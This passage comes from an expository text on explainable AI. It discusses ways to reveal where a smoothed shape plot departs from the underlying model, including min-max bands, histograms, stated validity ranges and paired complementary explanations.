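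A more compact option comes from software for very long time series. *Mr. Plotter* (2021) divides a series into short stretches and draws the minimum, average and maximum of each, which preserves the outline of the raw data. With stretches of ten units, the band between the minimum and maximum in the example would run from 0.4 to 0.6 between 70 and 80, and from 0.2 to 0.8 between 80 and 90. Readers could tell from the wider band that the curve varies more in the second stretch, but not exactly where it changes.

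A plot that confuses such a band with a confidence interval could make matters worse. With plenty of data, a confidence interval around the smoothed line could be so narrow that, at 82, it would exclude the contribution the model uses. Hegselmann and colleagues left confidence intervals out of their experiment with doctors, so it gives no evidence on whether they help people read shape plots.

Another remedy is to show how many records lie in each part of the range. The data scientists who tried Gamut used its histograms for this, but all of them had the histograms, so the study cannot show how much the histograms helped. A reader of the smoothed picture could see from a histogram that 3% of records lie between 80 and 85, but not that the picture is wrong about them.

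The developer can also state where the picture is valid, for example: "This line matches the model everywhere except between 80 and 85, where the model's contribution is 0.4 lower." Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, doubt that warnings about an explanation's limits are enough. They argue that an explanation leaves out too many things to list, that people may not understand the warnings or know how to apply them, and that warnings can reduce trust. They propose pairing each explanation with another that fills its most misleading gap. The second explanation should mostly add new information, but overlap enough with the first that people can connect them. They have not yet tested with readers whether such pairs work better than warnings.

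Their objection about length is weaker for a smoothed shape plot. A program can list every range where the plot differs from the model by more than, say, 0.05, although nobody can list everything that people might wrongly infer from the curve. In the example, the program's list has one entry. If it has forty, the developer has probably smoothed the curve too much.
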